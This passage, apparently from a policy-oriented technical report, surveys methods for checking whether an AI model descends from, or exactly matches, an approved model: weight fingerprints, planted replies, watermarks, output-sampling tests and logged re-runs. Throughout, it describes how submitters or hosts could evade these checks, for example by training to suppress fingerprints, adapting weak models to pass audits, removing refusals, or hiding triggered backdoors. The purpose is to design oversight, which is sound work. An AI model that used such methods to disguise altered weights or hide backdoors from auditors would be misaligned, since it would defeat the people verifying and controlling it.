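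There is still little evidence that the method works on the models an authority would care about most. Kimi K3 has over 90,000 times as many weights as the language models in the main benchmark, which all came from only eight training runs. The method also requires both models to have the same number of blocks and the same width, so adding a single block to an approved model makes the comparison impossible. The aligned test from Stanford works better on models altered in this way.

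### How the methods compare

Several groups have proposed fingerprints of this kind, mainly to help companies prove that someone has copied their model. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) multiplies two of the attention matrices together and keeps the product's largest singular values and eigenvalues, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs. Shuffling doesn't change these values. One version of HuRef compares the directions of the weights, and another combines weights with chosen input tokens to get quantities that shuffling doesn't change. REEF compares the models' internal activity while they process the same text, rather than their weights.

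The developers of SELF tested all three on LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven families, using the second version of HuRef:

| Method | Overall accuracy | Derivatives found when 1% of unrelated pairs also match |
|---|---|---|
| SELF | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| HuRef | 98.3% | 88.8% |
| REEF | 89.4% | 62.7% |

SELF had some advantage here, because its developers ran the comparison and chose the cut-off that gave SELF its highest accuracy on LeafBench. Small changes to the cut-off made little difference, though.

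Methods that compare weights directly work less well after heavy fine-tuning. *ATTNDIFF*, a 2026 paper by a different group (Zhang, Xu and colleagues), introduced a fingerprint based on attention. The method gives a model pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as a statement that parallel lines "never" or "always" intersect, and records how the model's attention shifts between the two. The paper compared this fingerprint with others on derivatives of Llama 2 7B. All the methods in the next table scored above 0.99 for models with up to 1.8 billion tokens of further training, but their scores diverged beyond that point.

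| Derivative | Tokens of further training | HuRef (directions) | HuRef (invariant) | REEF | AttnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance | 5 million | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.939 | 0.731 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CodeLlama | 500 billion | 0.530 | 0.511 | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

Zhang and colleagues' SELF paper gives very different HuRef scores for several of the same derivatives. For CodeLlama, the direction score is 0.01 in that paper and 0.53 in the table. Both papers describe a decline, but a verifier couldn't use either to set a cut-off with much confidence.

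A more serious problem is that the table contains only related models. A score of 0.996 for Llemma is impressive only if unrelated models score much lower. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, checked this with 56 models from seven families. They compared 14 source models with the whole set, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones, and called any score of at least 0.5 a match. (The first version of HuRef couldn't handle some quantized models, so it faced slightly fewer pairs.)

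| Method | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| HuRef (directions) | 91.7% | 100% |
| HuRef (invariant) | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | 100% | 0% |
| AttnDiff | 100% | 28.6% |
| Trajectory fingerprint | 100% | 100% |

REEF classified every pair as a match, partly because it uses a similarity measure called centered kernel alignment, which is inflated when there are few test sentences and many numbers per sentence. AttnDiff uses the same measure. Tang and colleagues calculated it for two sets of random noise, each with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers, and got 0.976. A corrected formula gave 0.001. But even with the correction, seven unrelated language models had an average similarity of 0.69. Models that learn from similar text seem to represent it in similar ways, so a method that compares only those representations can't easily tell whether two models are related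 or were only trained on similar text.

Tang and colleagues found that AttnDiff gave unrelated models an average score of 0.751, whereas its developers reported scores below 0.22. A cut-off of 0.5 also disadvantages AttnDiff, because its related pairs averaged 0.988 and a higher cut-off would have rejected more of the unrelated models. Choosing a cut-off is still hard. In Zhang and colleagues' AttnDiff paper, which tested 36 related and 33 unrelated models, a cut-off of 0.25 found every derivative, but the results imply eight false matches. A cut-off of 0.9 had no false matches but missed eight derivatives.

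Tang and colleagues' own fingerprint measures how a sentence's representation changes through the model. For each layer, it records the size of the change, how that compares with the previous layer's change, and how far the representation has moved in total. Shuffling affects none of these. The method did best in this comparison, but its inventors chose the models and ran the tests, and nobody else seems to have repeated them yet.

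### Tests against people trying to evade them

A hostile submitter who knows how the test works may train the model to evade it. SELF reports an attempt to make Llama 2 7B unrecognisable in this way. The model became much worse at predicting text, but its distance from the original stayed below 17, well short of the cut-off of 24. An attempt to make it pass for Qwen2.5 also failed.

The centered residual signature was easier to suppress. In a tiny network, Thakur and Khoury got the score down to the level of an unrelated model while raising the network's error by only 1.5%. Getting it safely below that level raised the error by 12%. They don't claim that these numbers carry over to language models, but a 1.5% increase in error wouldn't deter many people.

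Anyone who holds both models can calculate a score that depends only on the weights, so an attacker can keep adjusting a model privately until it passes before submitting it. Fingerprints based on test sentences, or probes, can avoid this if the verifier keeps the probes secret. AttnDiff tested the effect of a partial leak by training a derivative of Google's Gemma 2 to evade 12 of its 60 probe pairs. The derivative's score on those 12 fell from 0.992 to 0.738, but its score on a fresh set of probes was still 0.991. The test covered only one pair of models and a short training run, so a more determined attacker might do better.

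The trajectory fingerprint also relies on secret probes. Tang and colleagues report that it is robust to attackers who know the whole method except the probes. An authority that used it would have to replace the probes from time to time and run every approved model on the new ones.

The choice of probes also makes false claims possible. SELF reports that a search for suitable inputs raised HuRef's similarity score for two unrelated models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5-7B, from 28% to 95% without changing either model. It also reports that switching to a different set of questions was enough to raise REEF's score for Llama 2 and an unrelated Mistral model from 0.20 to 0.68. The submitter must therefore have no say in which probes the verifier uses.

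### Checking against a long list

An authority would compare each submitted model with every model on its list, and errors accumulate. Suppose a test wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs, the list contains 100 models, and the submitted model is unrelated to all of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The authority would find a false ancestor for about 63% of new models. Reducing that to 1% would require an error rate of about 0.01% per comparison. The errors probably wouldn't be fully independent, because a real list would contain several versions of the same model, and a submission that falsely matches one version will tend to match the others. The chance of any false match would therefore be lower than 63%, but false matches would come in groups and look more convincing.

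Zhu and colleagues' exact test easily meets the stricter standard if nobody has disguised the model, since its p-values for real derivatives are hundreds of orders of magnitude below 0.01%. The other methods have to estimate their error rates by testing many unrelated models. If a verifier compares an approved model with n unrelated ones and sets the threshold at the highest score, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). Thakur and Khoury had seven unrelated models for Llama 2, so they could support an error rate of 12.5% at best. A rate of 1% would require 99 models and a rate of 0.01% would require 9,999, all trained independently and with the same shape as the approved model. There may be no such models for one the size of Kimi K3.

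Testing many pairs doesn't solve this problem. Tang and colleagues found no false matches in 672 pairs of unrelated models, but the models came from only seven families, which gives 21 possible pairings of families. If each pairing counts as only one trial, a true false-match rate as high as 13% would still produce no false matches about one time in twenty.

### What shared descent doesn't settle

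A match does not indicate how a model behaves. Zhang and colleagues' tests of SELF included two derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B: the developer's official chat version and an "abliterated" version, altered to stop refusing requests. To four decimal places, both were at a distance of 0.6330 from the base model. SELF examines only some of the attention weights in the first eight layers, and the edit that removed the refusals presumably did not change those. Behaviour can also change a lot within a lineage. Zhu and colleagues found that the predictions of CodeLlama, a derivative of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did.

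Some methods can estimate how much a derivative has changed. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, note that older fingerprints give nearly every fine-tuned model a score close to 1, however much training it has had. They instead measure how far the main directions in each weight matrix have rotated. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.976 after they fine-tuned it on a tenth of an instruction dataset, and 0.889 after they used the whole dataset. Meta's own chat version scored 0.814. The score could help a reviewer see that a "lightly fine-tuned" model has had extensive training. It wouldn't show that a small change is harmless, because a small change is enough to remove a model's refusals.

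Lineage tests also usually don't show which model descends from the other. The centered score is the same whichever model comes first, and Zhu and colleagues' tests can't distinguish a parent and child from two siblings. This matters when the parent is more dangerous than the child. If an authority approved Kimi K3.1 Pro because Moonshot had weakened its ability to write exploits, a lineage test would presumably match the original K3 to it as readily as it would match a harmless derivative.

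Papers also define "related" differently. Chen and colleagues give fairly high scores to models from the same series, such as the 3-billion and 7-billion versions of Qwen2.5, even when neither contains the other's weights. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), which compares groups of units that tend to be active together, likewise treats Qwen models of different sizes as one family. This broad definition could help identify who made a model, but an authority checking whether someone started from approved weights needs a narrower one that covers only models derived from those weights.

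Distillation falls outside that definition, however much the student learns from its teacher. Thakur and Khoury trained small students from scratch to imitate their models, and the students agreed with their teachers on 79% of next-token predictions but scored only about 0.002 for lineage. The word "distill" can mislead, because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, also used it for several models that it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1. SELF matches these models to Qwen and Llama, whose weights they contain, so an authority worried about R1 would not learn from the match that they were trained on R1's outputs.

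If a merged model contains only a little of an approved model, the approved model's pattern may be too faint to detect. On LeafBench, a model called dot-v2.7 contained a small share of TinyLlama's weights, and SELF, HuRef and REEF all missed the connection. How much copying makes such a model a derivative is also arbitrary. In one of their tests, Thakur and Khoury counted a network as related only if at least half of its blocks came from the reference model, so a network with a quarter of its blocks copied counted as unrelated.

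### Sending a suspected derivative to review

The authority can therefore use a lineage test to help decide how to examine a model, but shouldn't use it to decide whether the model may run. Suppose the hospital says its model comes from an approved one. If the test finds a match, reviewers can start from the approved model's existing results and concentrate on what fine-tuning may have changed, especially refusals. If it finds no match, they examine the model as if it were new. Thakur and Khoury likewise recommend combining their score with release records and human review before drawing conclusions about a model's origin.

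This arrangement reduces the harm from errors and the incentive to cheat. Someone who disguises a derivative gets a full examination instead of a shorter one. A false match would give an unrelated model the shorter examination, so even the shorter examination has to include tests of dangerous behaviour. The authority could also keep fingerprints of models it has rejected and look more closely at anything that matches one. These would take little storage, because a SELF fingerprint consists of 4,096 numbers, however large the model is.

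## Recognising a derivative from its answers

Lineage tests on weights are useless to a verifier who can't get the weights. A company that runs a model as an online service normally lets outsiders see only the model's answers. If an authority suspects that the service is running a forbidden derivative, perhaps on chips outside the scheme, it may have to send questions and study the replies. It can look for replies the developer planted in the model, quirks the model already had, or a watermark in the text.

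### Planted replies and natural quirks

To plant a fingerprint, a developer trains the model to give unusual replies to secret questions. The verifier later sends these questions to the suspect service and checks for the replies. An unrelated model is very unlikely to produce them by chance, so a few matches are strong evidence that the service runs the fingerprinted model or a derivative of it. Early schemes used random-looking text as questions, while newer ones use natural questions with improbable but on-topic replies.

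Ordinary use can easily break a fingerprint that depends on exact memorised text. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues found that quantising or fine-tuning the model, or just giving it a different system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), often reduced detection to zero.

Natural quirks require no preparation by the developer, so a verifier can use them on models that are already public. Some methods search for odd strings that make one model give a chosen answer but don't work on unrelated models. Others send the same questions to two models and compare the replies. Tests that use only a model's answers are known as black-box tests. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) recount how such tests led to the withdrawal in 2024 of Llama3-V, an unacknowledged derivative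 of another group's model.

Looking for quirks is unreliable as a general method, though. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared five black-box methods on 149 models from LeafBench, allowing at most 200 queries per model. The best was the paper's own method, ZeroPrint, which changes a few words in a question and measures how the answer shifts. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs also matched, it found 36.6% of derivatives. REEF, which examines a model's internal activity, found 63.4%, and the best test on weights in the previous section found 97.9% on its own version of the benchmark. Shao and colleagues think black-box methods find fewer derivatives because each layer of a network discards some information about the weights, so little of it reaches the answer.

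### Watermarks in the weights

Most text watermarks are added by software as the model generates text. In the common red-green scheme, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens at each step, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the green tokens in a text. But people who run an open-weight model control that software and can switch the watermark off, so the developer has to put the signal into the weights, either by training the model to imitate a watermarked copy of itself or by editing the weights directly.

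GaussMark edits the weights. It adds a small random number to each weight in one part of the model, and these numbers serve as the secret key. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, give the statistic for detecting it, which in slightly simpler notation is

z = (ξ · g) / (σ ‖g‖)

The terms are:

- ξ is the list of random numbers that the developer added, one for each marked weight.
- σ is the standard deviation of the bell curve from which the developer drew them.
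- g also has one entry for each marked weight. The entry measures how quickly the log-probability of the text, according to the original model, would rise if that weight increased.
- ξ · g is the result of multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding the products.
- ‖g‖ is the length of g, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

A large positive z means that the developer's changes make this particular text more likely, as expected if the marked model wrote it. If the text has no connection with the key, z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then exceeds 2.33 1% of the time, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

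For example, suppose there are two marked weights, with ξ = (0.03, −0.01), σ = 0.02 and g = (4, −3). Then ξ · g = 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15 and ‖g‖ = 5, so z = 0.15 / (0.02 × 5) = 1.5. Chance alone would produce a score that high about 7% of the time. Real marks cover at least 10 million weights, so many slight effects can add up. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a marked model's continuation of a news story scored 4.51, and the unmarked model's scored −0.65.

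The verifier needs the key and the original model for this calculation, but not the suspect's weights or the prompt that produced the text.

MarkTune strengthens the signal by fine-tuning the marked model, rewarding a high z and penalising poor writing. On Qwen3-4B, this raised the share of 200-token passages detected from 78.8% to 96.4%, at a 1% false-positive rate. MarkTune detected only 41.4% of 50-token passages.

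### What ordinary changes do to a watermark

In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) put watermarks into Llama 2 7B, modified the model in common ways, and checked 100 passages of 200 tokens after each change. The table gives the percentage of passages in which they detected each of two watermarks, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The first is a red-green watermark that the model learned by imitation.

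| Change to the marked model | Red-green, trained in | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 |
| Quantization to 4 bits (NF4 format) | 98 | 97 |
| Pruning half of the weights (Wanda method) | 100 | 97 |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50 | 68 |
| Adapter trained on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 99 | 96 |
| All weights trained on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55 | 66 |
| All weights trained on web text, 500 steps | 35 | 48 |
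| All weights trained on web text, 2,500 steps | 22 | 29 |

None of the five watermarks tested survived every kind of modification. Quantization and pruning do little damage, probably because both are designed to preserve the model's calculations. Fine-tuning all the weights on ordinary web text does the most damage, since it trains the model to write without the watermark. The watermark fades fastest on the subject the fine-tuning covers, so a model fine-tuned on mathematics may still carry a clear watermark when it writes news stories.

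*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) describes a watermark added by editing only the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into scores for possible next tokens. At a 1% false-positive rate, the watermark was detectable in essentially every passage, even after quantization. After training the model to follow instructions, Bakshi and colleagues detected the watermark in all the model's news passages but only 69.9% of its answers to instructions. For GaussMark, the figures were 77.5% and 30.1%.

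OpenStamp has two drawbacks for an authority. Its detector compares how likely a text is under the marked and original models, and the typical score of unmarked text depends on who wrote it, so the authority can't work out the chance of error from a score. The developer must also keep the original last layer secret, so the method can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

The other improvement helps watermarks survive merging. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) blend the model with its unmarked original in random proportions at every training step, and adjust the weights so that the blend carries the watermark. This raised detection after one common type of merge by an average of 25 percentage points over ordinary training, and by up to 51. Detection of GaussMark, which they tested for comparison,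 fell from about 89% to 34% after a merge in equal proportions.

Fine-tuning still weakens their mark. Detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject the models were fine-tuned on, and to 28–40% on other subjects. Merging the German and mathematics models restored some of the signal, making the merged model easier to detect than either model alone.

### How much quantization matters

The results for quantization conflict. Gloaguen and colleagues found that it hardly affected the watermarks, even at 4 bits. Similarly, Bakshi and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization lowered GaussMark's detection rate on Llama 2 7B only from 84.6% to 84.2%. But Zhao and colleagues report that 8-bit quantization, which is milder than 4-bit, cut MarkTune's detection rate from 96.4% to 75.4%. Pruning a fifth of the weights cut the rate to 83.8%, and merging in equal proportions cut it to 58.4%.

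The choice of false-positive rate probably accounts for some of this, because a strict threshold makes the same weakening look much worse. If the scores for marked text also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, MarkTune's fall from 96.4% to 75.4% at a 1% false-positive rate would correspond to a fall from about 99% to 91% at the 5% rate that Gloaguen and colleagues used.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Bakshi and colleagues also used a 1% rate. MarkTune makes finer adjustments to the weights than GaussMark does, and rounding might erase some of them. Zhao and colleagues also ran the test on a different model, Qwen3-4B, and nobody seems to have separated the two effects. An authority could quantize each marked model itself and measure how much of the mark remains, without waiting for that question to be settled.

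### Collecting many answers

These detection rates are for single passages, because watermarks are mainly meant to show whether a model wrote a particular text. A verifier who wants to identify the model behind a service can request thousands of passages. After the longest training run in the table, GaussMark was still detectable in 29% of passages, compared with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Over a hundred passages, that difference would be unlikely to arise by chance if the false alarms were independent. But the verifier uses the same key every time, so an unrelated model whose style happened to suit the key could set off many false alarms. The verifier would need to test the key on unrelated models first.

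The fingerprint that Gloaguen and colleagues propose in place of planted replies uses this idea. They train a red-green watermark into the model's answers on one broad subject, such as anything written in French, and leave its other answers alone. The verifier asks 1,000 questions in French, joins the answers together and calculates, apart from a small correction,

z = (s − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ) / n)

where s is the share of green tokens, γ is the share expected without a watermark, and n is the number of tokens. Suppose that γ is 25% and that fine-tuning has weakened the mark until s is only 27%. A single answer of 200 tokens gives z ≈ 0.65, which is no evidence at all. A thousand such answers give z ≈ 20.7, which is overwhelming.

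Gloaguen and colleagues tested models with 1 to 8 billion weights in 25 ordinary situations, including fine-tuning, quantization and pruning, and reported detecting the fingerprint every time. A weight-based watermark can therefore be strong enough to identify a model, even though it may be too fragile to identify the source of one essay.

### Hosts who want to hide the model

None of the tests so far involved much effort to avoid detection. Nasery and colleagues tested ten black-box fingerprinting schemes by acting as a dishonest host, and measured the share of fingerprint checks that failed. The host evaded every check in eight schemes, 94% in a ninth and 65% in the tenth. The models remained nearly as useful to ordinary customers, judging by four standard benchmarks.

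They assumed that the host has the fingerprinted weights, can alter them, and knows how the scheme works but not the secret choices behind a particular fingerprint. The verifier sees only the answers. These assumptions would fit someone running a public open-weight model as a service. They also assumed that the host has no other model of equal quality to write the answers. This favours the verifier, because a real host may well have one.

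Nasery and colleagues urge designers to build schemes that resist a hostile host from the start. Most developers had tested their fingerprints only against mild changes, such as a short round of fine-tuning. The researchers also note that there is no standard measure of robustness under attack. Such a measure would cover how well the verifier's questions blend in with ordinary ones, since a host who recognises the questions can treat them differently.

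The most successful scheme is a watermark confined to certain subjects, the same general type as the French one. Gloaguen and colleagues report that theirs also withstood five attacks designed to defeat it, but an evasion rate of 65% suggests that those attacks were too weak. About a third of the checks still worked, so a verifier who could repeat them might identify the model.

### Comparing a suspect with control models

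A verifier can also test for descent directly, without looking for any particular mark. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, rely on the tendency of a fine-tuned model to go on making many of the same choices as its parent. Their test works as follows:

1. Choose many short, random prompts whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be a bad choice, because nearly every model would continue it the same way.
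2. Send them to the suspect, to the possible parent, and to several control models that are known not to be the suspect's ancestors.
3. Calculate how often the suspect gives the same next token as the parent, and how often it gives the same one as each control.
4. Conclude that the suspect is a derivative only if it agrees with the parent significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose that the suspect agrees with the parent on 550 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 450. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives

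z = (0.55 − 0.45) / √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 4.5

Here 0.5 is the average of the two rates. Chance would produce such a gap only a few times in a million. Because the verifier repeats the comparison for every control, the method also requires stronger evidence each time to keep the overall risk of a chance result at 5%.

The controls are necessary because no fixed level of agreement proves descent, as unrelated models trained on similar text also agree on many prompts.

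Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 public models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. It found 80% to 90% of the true parent-child pairs, and 90% to 95% of the pairs it identified were correct. That is impressive for a test that uses only one token per prompt, but if an authority acted on the results alone, 5% to 10% of its accusations would be false.

The 5% limit covers only bad luck in the choice of prompts, not a poor choice of controls. If the suspect and its supposed parent are both medical models and the controls are all general ones, the two may agree unusually often because of their shared subject, and the hospital's model could be wrongly matched to another medical model. A real match can also be missed if a control is an undisclosed descendant of the parent, or if the suspect has been fine-tuned very extensively.

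A list with several versions of one model causes a similar problem. With many possible parents, the method picks the one that agrees with the suspect most often and requires it to clearly beat all the others, as well as the controls. A derivative of Kimi K3 might agree almost equally often with K3 and K3.1 Pro, and the test would then report no parent. An authority could avoid this by treating close relatives as a single candidate.

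Nikolić and colleagues mainly considered people who customise a model without trying to defeat the test. They leave deliberate disguise to future work.

### When the cheat wants the mark to be found

Most of these tools are meant for ownership disputes, in which a cheater wants to hide the mark. If an allowlist treated a mark as proof of approval, a cheater would instead want the verifier to find it.

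Like any robust mark, this one can persist in a fine-tuned copy of the approved model. In the tests on Llama 2, both marks in the table were still detectable in at least 96% of passages of general text after 2,500 steps of adapter training on mathematics. Removing refusals takes much less training and would probably disturb the marks even less.

Finding a mark in a model's text doesn't prove that the model was made from the marked weights, because a model trained to imitate a marked model's outputs can pick up the mark. Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked copy of Llama 2 7B to imitate the outputs of a copy marked with MarkTune. The mark appeared in 91.6% of the imitator's passages, compared with 98.2% of the marked copy's. Both were copies of the same model, though, and nobody has shown that the mark would pass as easily to a smaller or differently built one.

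An open-weight watermark can't serve as a credential on an allowlist, because anyone who has the marked model can make it produce harmful text that carries the mark. Research on these watermarks has mostly set forgery aside, and Gloaguen and colleagues don't consider it a fundamental problem for the same reason. Their view is sensible if the mark is only meant to show which model a text came from.

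Requiring a mark would also shut out some legitimate users. If the hospital retrained all the weights on a large collection of clinical notes, its model might lose the mark, especially in medical answers, and the check would then refuse it. If someone made a model dangerous by removing its refusals with a small adapter, it would probably keep the mark and be admitted.

The tools are more useful for finding models that an authority has banned. If the authority withdraws approval from a model after discovering a dangerous ability, it may want to know which online services still run derivatives of it. A mark or a high rate of agreement with the banned model would be a good reason to inspect a service. But the operators would again have a motive to hide the connection, so Nasery and colleagues' results would apply, and finding no mark would be weak evidence that a service had stopped using the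 model.

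## Detecting any change to a running model

An authority that has approved one exact set of weights needs a test that detects any change, unlike tests for shared descent, which are meant to still work after fine-tuning. The authority can hash the weights as they load if it controls the chip. If the model runs on someone else's machines, the authority has to rely on the model's answers, records of the computation, or a cryptographic proof.

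### Why honest answers don't match exactly

Comparing a service's answer to a prompt with the answer from a trusted copy of the approved weights is an unreliable test, because the two often differ even when the service is running the approved weights. Rounding varies with the type of GPU, the software and how many requests the machine is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers to one prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it always picked the most likely token.

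*MarginGate* (2026) measured how often varying the number of requests processed together changes a token. For two small Llama models, the rate was between 0.32% and 0.59%. At a rate of 0.5%, a 200-token answer from an unchanged model has only a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of matching a rerun exactly.

A verifier therefore has to tolerate some differences, and will miss any change to the weights whose effects fall within that tolerance. The smallest change it can detect is larger when the verifier and the service use different chips.

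### Comparing samples of answers

Most services pick tokens partly at random, so even two samples from the same model differ. Model equality testing checks whether the service's answers differ from the reference model's by more than chance would explain. The version in Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, works roughly like this:

1. Choose about 25 prompts, such as passages from Wikipedia to continue.
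2. Collect about 10 answers per prompt from the service, and as many from the reference weights.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token. Find the average for pairs within the reference sample (A), pairs within the service's sample (B), and mixed pairs (C).
4. Calculate A + B − 2C.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate, to see how large a result chance would produce.

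If both samples come from one model, A, B and C are about equal and the result is near zero. If A = 12, B = 14 and C = 11, the result is 4, and the shuffling shows whether that is unusual.

With 250 answers from each of the two models being compared and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several forms of quantization and watermarking. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit copies from 32-bit originals. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples. After one pass through the data, or 42 steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is encouraging because an authority may not know what a derivative was trained to do.

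In the summer of 2024, the researchers audited 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and 11 failed. The reference sample can also come from a developer's official service, so the test works on models with secret weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test this way to three unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically distinct from the official ones. According to the paper, a pass covers only the samples tested and doesn't certify that the reseller is honest.

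A rank-based test needs only one answer per prompt from the service. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025; not the group behind the lineage tests) send 100 ordinary user prompts to the service and collect 100 answers to each from the reference weights. They score every answer by how high the reference model ranks its tokens as likely next tokens. For each prompt, they then find where the service's answer falls among the 100 reference answers. If it scores above 73 of them, its position is 0.73.

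For the approved model, these positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the n positions sorted from r₁ to rₙ, the test measures unevenness by

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

Four perfectly spread positions (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give ω² ≈ 0.02, the lowest possible value. Positions bunched at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give about 0.38.

Zhu and colleagues tested LoRA adapters trained on 500 examples, some harmless and some harmful. They detected a change within the first pass through the data, which took about 16 steps. Quantization was harder to detect. They averaged the detection rate over cases where the provider sent from none to all of its traffic to the changed copy. For 4-bit copies of three models, the average was 39% to 64%. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, it was 4.9%, about what a 5% false-alarm rate would produce with no change. Running the unmodified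 weights on a different GPU set off an alarm in 6% to 9% of trials.

A test can raise an alarm even when nobody has changed the weights. In the same study, model equality testing rejected a Mistral service every time because the service left out a space at the start of its answers. Once the researchers restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

Services that return the probability of each token reveal much more. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detected a single step of fine-tuning from these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the first token of each answer, not the probabilities. Both methods compare a service with its earlier behaviour, so an authority would first have to establish that the service was running the approved weights.

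### Services that imitate another model

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) showed in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that a provider who expects an audit can cheaply adapt a weak model to pass for a stronger one. The adapted models consistently got past representative fingerprinting methods and remained useful for ordinary work. The researchers assumed that the provider knows the auditor's method and the kind of prompts it uses, but not the exact prompts.

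They also proved, for a simplified case, that a small adapter can't make a weak model match a strong one on every input. But an auditor sends a limited number of queries and analyses the answers with a fairly simple test, so the imitation only has to be good enough to pass that test on those queries. A harmful derivative passed off as its approved parent would need even less disguising, because it already responds like the parent to most prompts.

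Fresh, ordinary-looking questions make this kind of preparation harder. *KBF*, by Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge that the model answers the same way every time, sometimes wrongly, and that other models often answer differently. The auditor records the official service's answers, then counts how many of the suspect service's answers differ. In tests on 16 commercial models, Fang and colleagues caught all 155 substitutions of one model for another of similar or lower price. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the initial preparation of the questions. In simulations where the provider swapped models for 15% of requests, an extended version detected the swapping 95% of the time.

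None of the 16 honest services in the main test set off a false alarm, but with so few services the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. More importantly for an allowlist, the swaps tested replaced whole models. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples would probably leave most of the recorded facts unchanged, and KBF is not guaranteed to catch a provider that recognises the questions.

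### Changes that rarely show

Even a provider who makes no effort to imitate anything can pass if the change seldom affects an answer. Suppose a modified model behaves differently on one prompt in a million. The chance that 10,000 random test prompts include at least one such prompt is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

Reaching 95% would take about 3 million prompts. One odd answer among millions would barely change an average, so the authority would also have to examine answers individually.

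Betley and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, which makes the change harder to detect. If the trigger is a secret phrase, random prompts will almost never contain it, however many the authority sends.

Real traffic is better to test because it contains the prompts that people use. Suppose one request in a thousand comes from customers who know the secret phrase. If the authority picks 10,000 logged requests at random and runs them through the approved weights, the chance that at least one contains the phrase is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. For a change that affects one real request in a million, 10,000 logged requests would again give only a 1% chance, but the authority can concentrate on requests about hacking or biology. The provider also can't treat the tested requests differently, because the test takes place after the answers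 have been sent.

All this depends on a complete log. An operator who can delete the incriminating requests will pass.

### Re-running logged answers

Re-running an answer takes less computing than producing it, because a model writes one token at a time, while a verifier who already has the whole answer can process all its tokens together, often three to five times as fast. Checking 1% of a service's traffic would therefore take roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of the computing the service uses.

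The token version of DiFR needs the approved weights, the prompt, the answer and the random seed that the service used. To choose a token, the software adds random noise to the model's score for each candidate and takes the highest total. With the same seed, the verifier can recreate the noise and calculate

gap = (s_v + T·g_v) − (s_c + T·g_c)

Here, s is a token's score, g is its noise, and T is the temperature, which controls how much the noise matters. The subscript v marks the token the verifier would have chosen, and c marks the one the service claims to have chosen. Suppose T = 1 and the verifier's best token has a score of 4.8 and noise of 0.6, for a total of 5.4. If the service chose a token with a total of 5.3, the gap is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it chose one with a total of 1.4, the gap is 4, which rounding is unlikely to explain.

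More than 98% of tokens from honest services matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues could separate 4-bit copies from originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens by averaging the gaps. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They set the false-alarm rate at 1%.

Activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, carry much more information than tokens. *TOPLOC*, by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), requires the service to record the 128 largest activations in the last layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. The record takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for all of the last layer's activations over the same tokens. The verifier recomputes the values and counts how many differ in their power of two. Unaltered runs on different GPUs and software differed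 on at most 28 of the 128 values, runs with an altered prompt on at least 67, and runs of a different model on at least 125. With a threshold of 38 differences, the method made no errors. In preliminary tests, though, 8-bit copies differed only slightly from 16-bit ones.

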